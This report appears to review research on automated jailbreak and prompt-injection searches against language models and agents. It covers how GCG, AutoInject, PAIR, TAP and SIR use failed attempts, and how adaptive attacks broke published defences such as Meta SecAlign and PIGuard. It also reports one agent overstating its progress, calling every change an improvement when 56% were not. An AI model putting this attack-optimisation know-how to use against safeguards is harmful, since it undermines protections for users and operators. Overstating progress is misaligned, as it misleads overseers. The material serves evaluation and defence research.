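Here Rᵢ is the reward of suffix i, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the whole group's rewards. If four suffixes have rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the successful one has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure has −0.58. The update lowers the probability of the failures, subject to clipping and a penalty for moving too far from the original generator. This is negative feedback as this report defines it, because rejected suffixes change what the generator writes next.

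The generator is a neural network, so lowering the probability of one suffix also changes the probability of others that depend on the same parameters. This lets the generator learn features that failures have in common, which it couldn't do with a separate logit for every suffix. It can also make a good suffix less likely because that suffix resembles a bad one.

When every suffix in a group fails, all the rewards are zero. None is above or below average, so the generator learns nothing. This happens often at first, because random suffixes almost never succeed. AutoInject therefore uses another language model to compare each suffix with the best one so far and estimate which is more likely to work. It adds that estimate to the reward, so that failed suffixes can have different rewards.

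Dividing by the standard deviation can exaggerate these differences. Rewards of 0.51, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.49 give advantages of about 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. The top suffix gets almost as large an advantage as a real success would in a group of failures, even though the comparison model rated it only slightly higher than the others. When no suffix has worked, the generator learns from that model's estimates of which failures are better.

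The ablations measured attack success on a set of simulated banking tasks, using two small OpenAI models as targets:

| Version | GPT-4.1-nano | GPT-5-nano |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 97.7% | 36.6% |
| No generator training | 88.3% | 19.4% |
| No comparison model | 95.1% | 25.0% |
| Neither | 90.5% | 17.4% |

Training the generator made a large difference on GPT-5-nano, where successes were rare. But the comparison was with a frozen generator, which learns from neither successes nor failures, so it doesn't show how much of the difference came from negative weights.

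The comparison model added about 12 percentage points on GPT-5-nano when the generator could learn, but only 2 when the generator was frozen. It therefore seems to have helped mainly by giving the generator something to learn from, including in groups where every suffix failed. These results still don't show how much of the benefit came from making worse failures less likely and how much from making better ones more likely. Testing a version with all negative advantages set to zero would help to separate the two effects.

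AutoInject also beat GCG on two open models with about 4 billion parameters, with success rates of 42.5% and 35.0% compared with 23.0% and 20.2%. But GCG optimised the probability of a fixed text, while success required the agent to take a particular action with the correct details. An evolutionary search that kept and modified promising suffixes nearly matched AutoInject without training a generator, reaching 40.0% and 35.0%. On GPT-5-nano, however, it reached 13.9%, compared with 36.6% for AutoInject.

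### Learning text from negative examples alone

To lower the probability of a particular sequence, a model may have to store information about it, and that information can affect what the model writes in another context. *Large Language Models Sometimes Generate Purely Negatively-Reinforced Text* (Roger, 2023) demonstrated this with harmless made-up passwords, each 16 tokens long and drawn from a set of 26 possible tokens.

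Roger first trained Pythia-160M, a small language model, to write random passwords after the word "regular". He then chose 2,560 other passwords and repeatedly trained the model to avoid them after that word. This stage used direct preference optimisation, which, like GASP, learns from pairs of preferred and dispreferred texts. Finally, he trained the model to write 95% of the avoided passwords after the word "reverse". He never rewarded it for writing the remaining 5% in any context.

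Even so, those held-out passwords became more likely after "reverse". Across eight runs, the average probability of their tokens peaked about 13% above chance, at roughly 4.3% per token compared with 3.8%. Random passwords that the model had not memorised showed no increase. The model had stored information about the held-out passwords while learning to avoid them, and used it after learning to reverse that behaviour for the other passwords.

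The effect was small and needed a special setup. It disappeared when Roger removed the two prefixes or stopped freezing half of the network during the avoidance stage. It also appeared only in some of the models he tested, and only when the held-out passwords made up less than a quarter of the total. Roger expects long reinforcement-learning runs to produce the same result, but he didn't test this. A suffix generator normally has no training stage that rewards it for writing its past failures, so the experiment gives little reason to expect them to return in an ordinary search. But it does show that a low probability in one context is not the same as a ban, which would exclude the text in every context.

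## Showing failed attempts to a language model that writes the next one

AutoInject learns from failed suffixes by changing its generator's weights. A search can instead leave the weights unchanged and describe the failures in the generator's prompt, so any capable language model can be the generator, called the proposer here. The proposer reads the goal and a record of earlier attempts, then writes a new attempt. The search tries this attempt on the target, adds the result to the record and repeats the process.

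The record R from the earlier notation is now text, and the loop uses negative feedback if that text contains rejected candidates or anything derived from them. Like GASP, the loop needs only the target's responses, and its candidates are usually readable because a language model writes them.

Unlike the policy-gradient update, this loop has no formula for how a failure changes the next proposal. The proposer may avoid the failed attempt, vary it or repeat it.

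### Four kinds of feedback

Suppose the search is looking for an instruction that makes a model write a story of exactly 100 words. The first attempt asks for "a story of about 100 words", and the model writes 140. The search can report this failure to the proposer in several ways:

| Feedback | What the proposer reads |
|---|---|
| Verdict | The attempt failed. |
| Score | The story was 40 words too long. |
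| Verbatim attempt | The instruction itself, often with the story it produced. |
| Written diagnosis | "About" left too much room, so the next instruction should fix the number of sentences. |

A verdict carries little information when almost every attempt fails. If one attempt in 20 succeeds, a verdict gives about 0.29 bits on average, compared with one bit when success and failure are equally likely. A score also distinguishes between failures, showing that 110 words is closer than 140. Showing the attempt verbatim requires the proposer to infer what went wrong, and it takes up more of the prompt.

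A diagnosis is short and may apply to other tasks, but it can be wrong. In the toy search, a diagnosis that advised against b would have the same weakness as a ban on that token, although the proposer could still use b.

Prompt optimisation, which rewrites a model's instructions to improve its performance on ordinary tasks, uses several of these kinds of feedback. According to *AdaGEPA* (Chen, Wang and Chen, 2026), the OPRO method shows the proposer earlier prompts with their scores, while ProTeGi generates critiques from examples of the prompt's performance.

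The PAIR and TAP attack families also use a language model as the proposer. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) describes PAIR as a loop in which the proposer reads the target's last refusal and rewrites a single prompt, until an attempt succeeds or the budget runs out. TAP grows a tree of prompts and uses scores to decide which branches to extend or drop, much like the beam search described earlier.

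The scores in these loops come from another language model, which can be wrong. In Franco's tests, a panel of five models re-examined the responses that the search had marked as successes, and upheld a success only if at least four of the five agreed. The panel upheld between 16% and 94% of these successes, depending on the method and the target, with the lowest rate for PAIR against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Because PAIR stopped when its scorer reported a success, many of those searches ended on attempts that the panel counted as failures.

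### Diagnosing failures in SIR

*SIR* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence here for written diagnoses. Like AutoInject, SIR studies prompt injection, but its targets are agents that operate a computer through the screen, mouse and keyboard. The proposer uses a library of general strategies to write each attempt. When an attempt fails, a language model reads the record of the agent's actions in a second call, suggests why the attempt failed and writes a new strategy for the library. The search removes near-duplicates and limits the number of strategies.

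All cases share the library, so a failure on one case can change the first attempt on another. SIR determines success with a program that checks the computer's final state, which avoids the errors of a language-model judge. An attempt succeeds only if the agent also completes the user's original task.

Xiong and colleagues ran SIR with and without the diagnoses on the same 50 cases, allowing up to ten attempts per case in both versions:

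| Target | Without diagnoses | With diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 10% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 8% | 28% |

The diagnoses added ten successful cases on two of the targets and seven on the third. The version without them also made repeated attempts, choosing strategies at random each time, so the gain does not come from trying more often. But the two versions didn't use the same amount of computation, because writing the diagnoses took extra model calls.

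The ablation also doesn't show that the failures were necessary. The version with diagnoses had a larger library, and a language model might have written useful new strategies without reading about any failures. The ablation didn't compare diagnoses with verdicts, scores or verbatim attempts either, so it can't show whether a diagnosis is the best form of feedback.

Another test shows that the lessons carry over to new cases. Xiong and colleagues froze the library and made one attempt on each of 50 cases involving a task that SIR had not seen while building the library. The new strategies raised success from 28% to 48% on Opus 4.6, from 12% to 20% on Opus 4.8, and from 6% to 26% on Gemini. No analysis took place during this test, so the gain came from strategies SIR had already learned.

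This may also explain why SIR usually succeeds quickly when it succeeds. It averaged 1.2 to 3.2 attempts on the cases it solved, depending on the target. So few attempts leave little chance to learn from failures on the same case, but the library may already contain lessons from earlier cases.

### Why most successes come early

Franco's study, which first appeared in June 2026, found a similar pattern in methods that don't share lessons between cases. It tested 7,826 requests, and a later revision added a third Anthropic model. TAP could take up to three steps per request. The first step produced slightly more than half of its successes against both Claude Fable 5 (247 of 477) and Fable 5.1 (364 of 670). These shares are approximate because the totals don't match the 393 and 685 confirmed successes the study reports elsewhere for the same runs. PAIR's successes against Opus 4.8 were more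 spread out, but most still came in the first two rounds.

Franco concludes that further iterations bring diminishing returns. But this pattern doesn't show whether feedback helps, because independent attempts would produce it too. Suppose there are 100 cases, and each attempt has a 50% chance of success on half of them and no chance on the rest. Three rounds of independent attempts would produce 25, 12.5 and 6.25 successes on average. The first round produces 57% of the successes because the search solves many of the easier cases first and leaves the harder ones.

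A fairer test compares second attempts by two proposers, only one of which has read about the first failure. In January 2026, Google DeepMind reported that repeated independent first attempts beat its full iterative procedure. The SIR ablation suggests the opposite, so the value of feedback seems to depend on the method and setting.

The effect of feedback may also depend on the target. Franco compared TAP with a method that rewrites each request once and uses no feedback from the target. TAP succeeded much more often on Opus 4.8 (8.5% vs. 3.0%) and Fable 5 (5.0% vs. 0.4%), but only slightly more often on Fable 5.1 (8.8% vs. 7.6%). These comparisons don't isolate the effect of feedback, because TAP also makes more attempts per request. The study also used a newer proposer against Fable 5.1, which complicates comparisons between the targets.

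Prompt optimisation is a harmless setting in which to compare iteration with independent attempts. *SPLICE* (Acharya, Studans and colleagues, 2026) compared several searches with "best-of-N", which writes N new versions of the starting prompt and keeps the best. In classifying the sentiment of film reviews, the best iterative search, which always kept the best prompts it had found so far, beat the best version of best-of-N without critiques by 3.7 percentage points. Two other iterative searches, which could lose their best prompt, did worse than best-of-N with a written critique.

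On a set of difficult science questions, the iterative search scored only 1.3 points higher than ten independent attempts, a difference within the noise. The independent attempts used about 6% as many tokens. On a third task, the proposer had to improve the instructions for a model that rates answers. The iterative search raised the correlation with human ratings from 0.56 to 0.67, while best-of-N did slightly worse on average than the starting instructions. Part of this difference comes from a rule that best-of-N must replace the starting instructions, even if all the new ones are worse.

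Improvements also became rarer as SPLICE went on. In a single run on the sentiment task, 92% of new prompts beat the prompt they came from at the second step, but only 8% to 17% did at the fourth and fifth steps. As a prompt gets better, fewer changes improve it. This explanation applies less well to attacks with a yes-or-no goal, where a search stops after its first success, so every attempt has failed in the remaining cases.

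### Copying a failed attempt

Reading about a failure can make a proposer more likely to repeat it. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, measured this with small models that use software tools such as a calendar and a list of contacts. When a model makes an invalid call to a tool, the surrounding program normally adds the call and the error message to the prompt, then asks the model to continue. Let C be the prompt before the call, a the failed call and o the error message. The corrective gain is:

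G = log p(a | C) − log p(a | C, a, o)

If G is positive, recording the failure makes the model less likely to repeat the call. Gumaan found that G was negative on average for all six models tested, which had 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. The average was about −1.03 per token of the call, so the odds of each token rose by a factor of about 2.8. Among four possible calls, the failed call's share of the probability rose from 0.06 before the failure to 0.54 afterwards.

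To check whether the models had misunderstood the error messages, Gumaan replaced each message with a neutral note that the program had recorded the call. The presence of the failed call in the prompt accounted for 83% of the effect. Longer and more helpful error messages made no measurable difference, and neither did an instruction not to repeat failed calls. Recording the same failure two or three times made another repeat even more likely.

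The correct call also became more likely, because it usually shares most of its tokens with the failed one. But its probability rose by less than the failed call's.

Replacing the failed call with a short written diagnosis of the error, which didn't quote the call, removed 76% of the effect. A bare note that the call had failed worked at least as well, so the benefit came from removing the call's exact wording rather than from the diagnosis.

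Gumaan then let one model with 0.5 billion parameters work through 24 tasks, with up to six steps per task. It always chose the most likely next token. The repeat rate here is the share of failed calls that exactly matched an earlier failure on the same task:

| What the model received after a failure | Repeat rate | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Failed call and error message | 31% | 42% |
| The same, with an instruction not to repeat | 24% | 58% |
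| Description instead of the failed call | 16% | 33% |
| Failed call and error message, with a ban on repeats | 8% | 42% |
| Description, with a ban on repeats | 7% | 33% |
| No trace of the failure | 80% | 33% |

The ban works like a visited record, but it acts while the model is writing. If the text so far matches all of a failed call except its last token, the program blocks that token. The model can still write a different call that begins the same way.

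Deleting the failure gave the highest repeat rate because it restored the prompt that had led to the mistake. A model that always picks the most likely token will write the same call again from the same prompt. Independent attempts can therefore help only if something varies between them, such as randomly sampled tokens.

Neither the description nor the ban helped the model solve more tasks. The ban stopped most repeats but gave the model no information about which other call to try. The model solved four more tasks with the instruction not to repeat than with the standard prompt, but the instruction's effect on the repeat rate was too uncertain to explain the gain. That result needs confirmation because it comes from one model and 24 tasks.

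Proposers in adversarial searches may copy less than these models did. Gumaan found that copying weakened with size within a model family, and Franco's proposers had 27 and 32 billion parameters. It is unclear whether the effect would disappear at that scale. When Gumaan extended the trend to larger models, the estimated size at which the effect would disappear ranged from 20 to 79 billion parameters, depending on which model Gumaan left out. Gumaan warns against relying on this estimate.

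Repeating an attempt is also less wasteful in an adversarial search than in tool calling. A language model that samples its answers at random may respond differently to the same prompt, while a tool rejects the same invalid call every time. If a failed attempt came close to succeeding, like the runners-up that best-first search keeps, even a near-copy of it can be useful.

### How much history to show

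A longer record of critiques might help a proposer more than a single critique. SPLICE normally shows the proposer the last five critiques and how much the best score rose after each. Acharya and colleagues varied the number of critiques shown on the sentiment task, running each version three times and choosing prompts by their accuracy on 300 examples.

Removing the history lowered accuracy by an average of 0.44 percentage points, much less than the 2.5-point standard deviation between runs. Showing two critiques instead of five lowered it by the same average amount. Showing ten lowered accuracy by 2.44 points, and the search stopped after an average of 5.3 steps instead of 12.7. Acharya and colleagues suggest that the longer history narrowed the range of prompts the proposer tried. On separate test examples, however, accuracy was only about half a point lower with ten critiques than with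 five, so it is less certain that the longer history does harm.

This experiment provides little evidence about the effect of showing rejected candidates, because the history doesn't contain the failed prompts. The best score in the history also can't fall, since the search always keeps its best prompt. A history that included the failed prompts might have a different effect.

There is somewhat better evidence for including a critique of the current prompt. Adding one to best-of-N raised accuracy on the sentiment task by 1.2 to 1.7 points at each of the five values of N tested. The confidence intervals overlapped, so the main evidence is that accuracy rose every time.

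In *AdaGEPA*, Chen and colleagues filled the proposer's feedback with examples that the current prompt handled badly or had repeatedly failed. This produced better prompts early in the search, but the gains didn't consistently last. A change that fixes the selected errors can damage something that already worked. Replacing at most one of the three examples in each batch gave higher average scores than the standard method on six benchmarks, with the same number of task runs. An attacker's proposer could face a similar problem if it is shown only what failed and loses the parts of an attempt that worked, but these experiments didn't test that.

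### Verdicts without numbers

More detailed feedback may add little if the search already chooses well what to keep. Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, tested an agent that repeatedly revised its work while a simulation of users, which the agent could not access, measured the results. In a small pilot, the average result was 113.0 when the agent received the measurements and 110.0 when it learned only whether the loop had accepted each change.

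Park and Choi attribute most of the benefit to the rule that accepted or rejected changes, not to the numbers shown to the agent. This suggests that the benefit came mostly from selection rather than negative feedback. But even in the reduced version, the agent still learned when the loop had rejected a change, so the comparison doesn't show that feedback was unnecessary.

The accuracy of the verdict mattered more. In the main experiment, the agent described its change as an improvement in all 54 cycles, but in 56% of them the measured result stayed the same or got worse. A separate judge read the work and the changes, but not the users' measurements. Of the changes it accepted, 44% made the result worse, and it rejected 38% of the real improvements.

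The judge made no false acceptances on another task, where it could check success by reading the work itself. Attacks on a chat model are closer to that task, because the judge can read the whole response, while SIR has to check what an agent did to a computer. However, Franco's panel often disagreed with the scorer even when both could read the response. A proposer that receives such scores may treat a failure as a success or abandon a near miss, however detailed the feedback is.

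## Testing whether the feedback itself helps

A search that uses rejected candidates usually differs from GCG in other ways too. It may sample differently, run a second model or make more attempts, and any of these could explain a better result. Testing whether the feedback helps requires an experiment that changes only the feedback.

### What to hold fixed

The searches being compared should have the same objective, starting suffixes, suffix length and total computation. In *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (2025), the search lengthens the suffix, tries a wider range of candidates or runs for more steps after an attempt fails. A search that received the same extra resources at random, rather than in response to failures, might improve just as much.

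Methods differ in how much computation they use per step or candidate, so matching those counts does not equalise it. *Claudini* counts arithmetic operations instead. For a model with N parameters, it estimates 2N operations per token for a forward pass and 4N for a backward pass. Computing a gradient takes one of each, so it uses as much computation as scoring three candidates. The count should also include the computation used to train and run any draft model or generator.

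*LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) recommends comparing searches either by their success rates at a fixed budget or by the computation they need to reach a fixed success rate.

Both searches also need the same amount of tuning, since researchers tend to tune their own method carefully but run the baseline with its published settings. Researchers should choose settings for both searches on one group of targets and report results on another.

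Detecting a small difference between searches requires many test cases. If one search succeeds 50% of the time and another 55%, an experiment would need about 1,600 cases per search to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Running both searches on the same cases from the same starting suffixes reduces this number, because some of the variation in difficulty cancels out. Repeating each run with several random seeds shows how much the result depends on luck.

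### A control with shuffled losses

Even with all this held fixed, a search with feedback might do better for reasons unrelated to the information in the feedback. For example, lowering the probability of recently tried tokens makes the next batch more varied, and that variety could help even if the search lowered the probability of the wrong tokens.

A control can test this by shuffling the rejected candidates' losses among themselves before passing them to the feedback rule. The search still moves to the candidate with the lowest true loss after each batch, and the rule does the same calculations on the same numbers, but the losses no longer belong to the right candidates. Comparing the control with GCG shows the effect of the added calculations, and comparing it with the full method shows the effect of knowing which loss belongs to which candidate.

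In the toy search, the shuffled version might outperform the one that uses the true losses. After the first step, the true losses give b a penalty of 0.5 in the first position and 0.6 in the second. Shuffling the five rejected losses lowers each of these penalties to 0.36 on average, so the shuffled version is more likely to try (b,b). If it did perform better, that would show that the feedback was harmful on this table, which a comparison with GCG alone might not reveal.

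Some methods need a different control. A record of visited candidates doesn't use losses, so the simplest test is to add only that record to GCG, which Li and colleagues didn't do. For a language-model proposer, the control could be to show the model the same number of failed attempts from an unrelated case.

Controls often change more than the factor they are meant to test. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) compares GCG with a search that doesn't use gradients. GCG runs for ten steps, scoring 128 candidates and replacing one of ten suffix tokens in each. The other search runs for 500 steps and replaces all ten tokens at once with random ones. A difference in their results could come from the gradient, the number of tokens replaced at once or the number of candidates.

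*Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* has a cleaner design, because it changes only how GCG gets its gradient. In TROPT, Ben-Tov and Sharif instead keep the search method fixed and vary the loss, the starting text or the surrounding template. Neither paper tests the use of rejected candidates, but changing one part and holding the rest fixed would work for that too.

### When a lower loss doesn't mean more success

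An experiment can measure success rate or loss. Success rate is closer to what an attacker wants, but loss can show improvements too small to turn a failure into a success. However, the token-forcing loss only approximates the attacker's goal, so a lower loss may not mean a higher success rate.

Suppose the goal is to get a model to write a fairy tale, and the target text is one particular opening. Suffix A gives that opening a probability of 0.05 and other fairy-tale openings a total of 0.40. Suffix B gives the target 0.10 and the others 0.05. B has the lower loss, 2.3 compared with 3.0, but A produces a fairy tale three times as often if the model always continues the story it begins. Even a low loss doesn't guarantee a fairy tale, because the model may write the target opening and then change the subject.

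*AdvPrefix* (2024) found the second problem in GCG attacks on four models. Attacks with a low final loss rarely led to a direct refusal, but more than 80% of them still failed because other kinds of failure became more common. *TACS* (Xiao, 2026) found a similar gap during the search. After about step 350 of 500, the loss in GCG and a related method kept falling while the success rate barely changed.

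Loss still carries some information about success. In *Adversarial Reasoning at Jailbreaking Time* (2025), which searches over readable prompts, successful attempts had lower losses on average than failed ones. However, they also started with lower losses, so part of the difference may exist because some requests are easier than others. That part would not help a search choose between two candidates for the same request.

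An experiment on a method that learns from the losses of rejected candidates should report both the loss and the success rate. If the loss falls but the success rate doesn't rise, the feedback has helped the search minimise the wrong quantity. If neither improves, the feedback rule may not work.

### Random targets and 33 baselines

One way to avoid this disagreement is to make producing the target text the whole goal. In the main comparison in *Claudini*, a search has to make a model output ten tokens drawn at random from its vocabulary. Random tokens have no meaning to exploit, so the experiment measures only how well the search minimises the loss. The search controls a 15-token suffix, and the prompt contains no other text. The budget is 10¹⁷ operations, enough for about 550 steps of GCG with 512 candidates per step on a model with 7 billion parameters.

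The researchers implemented 33 published search methods, removing parts designed specifically for getting past safety training, such as judges and penalties for refusals. They also had an AI agent, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, design new methods. The agent read the existing code and results, wrote a new search algorithm, ran it and used the outcome to plan the next one. It did this 100 times, using five random targets and switching between three models when progress slowed.

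To give the published methods a fair chance, the researchers chose the 25 with the lowest average loss and tuned each one with Optuna, a program that uses earlier trials to choose the next settings. They left out probe sampling because tuning it would have meant trying many draft models. Tuning took 100 trials per method, or 2,500 runs in total, on Qwen-2.5-7B, compared with 100 experiments for the agent.

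In a comparison of several agents on that model, the strongest tuned baseline had a training loss of 1.70 and Claude's best method had 0.12. (Elsewhere, the paper gives 1.41 for the best tuned baseline.) On new targets, the losses were 2.45 and 0.26. The paper defines the loss as a sum over the ten tokens, but its pseudocode averages them, which fits the numbers better. If the losses are averages, a typical target token in training had a probability of about 0.18 with the baseline and 0.89 with Claude's method.

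The same experiment includes several methods from earlier sections. These are their average losses on new targets:

| Search | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-2-7B | Average over five models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 7.62 | 4.15 | 4.43 |
| GCG, tuned | 5.32 | 3.05 | 3.26 |
| Probe sampling | 6.68 | 4.12 | 4.10 |
| Annealed GCG | 11.63 | 9.69 | 9.95 |
| Faster-GCG | 10.65 | 12.38 | 10.83 |
| Claude's best method | 0.27 | 4.49 | 1.85 |

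Faster-GCG did much worse than GCG here, although it did better in Li and colleagues' own tests. On Llama-2, its loss was higher than the 10.4 that a model would get by giving every token the same probability. It ran with default settings, which may suit ordinary sentences better than random tokens, so this result is weak evidence about whether the visited record helps. It does show that a gain on one kind of target may not carry over to another.

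On Llama-2, tuned GCG beat Claude's best method by 1.44, even though Llama-2 was one of the models the agent had worked on.

Tuning on one model can also fail to carry over to another. When ADC, a published method that Claude built on, was tuned on Qwen, its loss fell from 8.62 to 5.24 on that model but rose from 6.63 to 10.89 on Llama-2. A fair test of a general claim therefore needs new models as well as new targets.

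The starting point also matters. Because the suffix was long enough to hold the whole target, GPT-5.5, another agent in the comparison, began its search with the target already in place. This gave a loss of 0.04 on new targets, the lowest of any method, without improving the search, and the researchers excluded it.

### Perturbing runs that stop improving

ADC represents each position as a weighted mixture of all the tokens, adjusts the weights by gradient descent and gradually forces each mixture towards a single token. Because it doesn't test batches of substitutions, it has no rejected candidates in the sense used here. Claude's best method combined two variants of ADC with a technique that rescales gradients inside the model, so the lowest loss in the experiment came from a search without negative feedback.

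When tuning stopped helping, Claude made the search respond to failure. The search carries out several runs in parallel and counts each run's steps without improvement. When a run's count reaches a limit, the search randomly replaces some of that run's tokens. A later version restores the run's best state before making these replacements.

This uses much less information than a visited record or a surrogate model. The search uses the fact that its recent steps haven't helped, but not which changes were bad or how bad they were. In the toy search, a run stuck at (c,c) would replace a random token even if it had already measured every alternative.

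The first version with random perturbation reached a loss of 0.369 on Qwen, and the second reached 0.899. Both beat the tuned baselines, but the method without random perturbation did better, with a loss of 0.12. Random perturbation is therefore not necessary for the best result, and restoring the best state before perturbing did not obviously help.

These comparisons can't show whether perturbation helps or hurts, because the three methods also differ in other settings. Each figure is also the lowest loss among a method's variants, and Claude tried 46 variations in the settings of the best method, 21 for the first perturbation method and only five for the second. Trying more variations gives a method more chances of a low loss, partly through luck on five training targets. A clean ablation would take one method, switch only the perturbation on and off, and tune both versions equally. A further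 control could perturb runs at random times, at the same average rate, to test whether the counter matters.

The agent also used negative feedback at a higher level, by reading the results of its own unsuccessful algorithms. When it started with only GCG instead of the full library of published methods and results, its best training loss was 2.12. This shows that the library helped, but not how much of that help came from knowing which methods had done badly. Optuna learns from poor trials too, so comparing it with the agent doesn't isolate the effect of feedback either.

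### Accepting worse candidates

Simulated annealing is another way to escape a local minimum. In its usual version, the search always accepts a better candidate. It accepts a candidate that is worse by Δ with probability exp(−Δ/T), and otherwise keeps the current one. T is a setting called the temperature, and as it falls, the search accepts worse candidates less often. *EVOREFUSE* (2025) uses this version to find harmless requests that models wrongly refuse.

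Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, apply the idea to a whole batch. Their method, T-GCG, draws the next suffix from the batch with probabilities:

P(s_b) = exp(−Δ_b/T) / Σ_m exp(−Δ_m/T)

Here Δ_b is the difference between candidate b's loss and the lowest loss in the batch. When T is close to zero, the search nearly always picks the best candidate, as GCG does. A higher T makes the other candidates more likely to be picked. The search discards the losses after this choice, so annealing is not negative feedback as defined here. But it tests the related idea that some candidates GCG rejects would have been better places to continue from.

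At (c,c) in the toy search, a temperature of 0.5 gives a 19% chance of moving to a pair that contains b, from which (b,b) is one substitution away. Tan and colleagues tested much lower temperatures, setting T to the current loss multiplied by an α of 0.005 or 0.01. At (c,c), where the loss is 4.1, the higher α gives a temperature of 0.041. The best candidate is then about 1,500 times as likely to be chosen as the next one, so the search would almost always stay in its cycle. Real batches are larger and may contain several candidates with nearly equal losses, in which case even a low temperature would affect the choice.

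Tan and colleagues tested T-GCG on Llama-3.2-1B with ten random seeds. They judged success in two ways, by checking for refusal phrases and by asking GPT-4o whether the answer was harmful. The figures in brackets are standard deviations:

| Search | No refusal phrase | Harmful according to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 68.7% (5.1) | 39.9% (3.2) |
| T-GCG, α = 0.005 | 73.6% (4.8) | 37.8% (5.3) |
| T-GCG, α = 0.01 | 66.9% (3.6) | 31.8% (3.8) |

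The lower temperature seems to have reduced refusals slightly, without producing more harmful answers. The higher temperature reduced harmful answers by eight percentage points, more than the variation between seeds would explain. On this evidence, moving to worse candidates didn't help, and doing it more often weakened the attack.

T-GCG also changes how the search builds its shortlists, drawing tokens at random with probabilities based on their gradients. Tan and colleagues didn't test the two changes separately, so the new shortlists could have caused the decline. They could also explain T-GCG's poor result in *Claudini*, where it also ran with default settings. The runs were small too, with 200 steps and 100 candidates per batch.

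### The missing experiment

The most direct test of whether GCG discards useful information would be to feed the losses of rejected candidates into its next gradient and leave the rest of the search unchanged. No published study appears to have done this. The full test would compare tuned GCG with two modified versions, one using the true losses and the other using shuffled losses.

TACS comes closest, although it changes how the search chooses from a batch and not how it computes the gradient. It scores each candidate by its current loss, its loss on the first few target tokens and an estimate of how much room it leaves for further progress. A small classifier then adjusts the scores. The search trains this classifier on candidates from successive batches and rejects most of those candidates, so information about rejections lasts beyond a single step.

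The classifier learns to recognise candidates that the main scoring rule favours more than a simpler rule would, and the search penalises them. It doesn't learn which candidates turned out well. Removing this correction reduced success from 96.0% to 89.5% on Llama-3-8B and from 77.8% to 74.5% on Llama-2-7B. These results suggest that some memory of past batches can help, but the paper doesn't report how they vary across seeds. The ablation removes the simpler scoring rule along with the classifier, so it can't show whether the classifier learned anything useful from the rejected candidates.

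Other methods leave the same question open. The breadth-oriented search of Xiao and colleagues, for example, changes both how many runs it starts and how it chooses among them.

### What a failed attack means for a defence

Researchers often test a defence by running an existing attack against it and reporting the attack's success rate. A low rate may mean that the defence works or that the search was too weak. A tester who saw only GCG's cycle in the toy search might conclude that no pair has a loss below 4.1, and running the search longer wouldn't correct the mistake.

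If an attack fails on all 100 test cases, the tester can be 95% confident that its true success rate on similar cases is below about 3%. That limit applies only to the attack they used, and testing it on more cases wouldn't show whether a different attack would succeed.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, show how large the error can be. They re-examined 12 published defences against harmful requests and prompt injection. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of them. When the researchers tailored an attack to each defence and gave it plenty of computation, most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time.

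Two of the defences try to keep an agent focused on its user's instructions by marking the trusted text or repeating the user's request. A fixed set of attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, but an adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, the fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time and the search 96%. The search was less successful against a filter called PIGuard, but still got past it in 71% of cases.

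Several of these attacks learned from failed attempts. One used the scores of a language model's earlier prompts to train it to write better ones. Another kept a population of prompts and had a language model modify them. When the defence was a filter, this search also received the filter's confidence score, which could show how close a rejected attempt had come to getting through.

The results don't show that this feedback caused the higher success rates. Nasr and colleagues changed the type of attack, the amount of computation and how closely the attack was tailored to each defence at the same time, and they didn't run versions without feedback. They wanted to find out whether each defence could be broken, which didn't require knowing which part of the attack broke it.

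A comparison between search methods should give each the same amount of computation, because otherwise the one with more could win without being better. But a test of a defence should not limit the attacker to a small amount, because real attackers may use more. Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence that fails after a day of computing on ordinary hardware shouldn't count as secure.

A defence can also block attacks that minimise the token-forcing loss without protecting the model from other attacks. If its developers know which target texts an attack will use, they can train the model to make those openings very unlikely. The search would then fail, but another attack might get the same harmful answer in different words. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* warns that training a defence with knowledge of the targets can distort its evaluation.

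Even a strong automated search may miss attacks that people find. On a selected subset of the defences and scenarios, Nasr and colleagues' search succeeded in 69% of cases, while participants in a red-teaming competition collectively succeeded in all of them. The search therefore failed in nearly a third of cases where a successful attack existed. The competition had more than 500 participants, so the comparison doesn't show that one person would beat the search.
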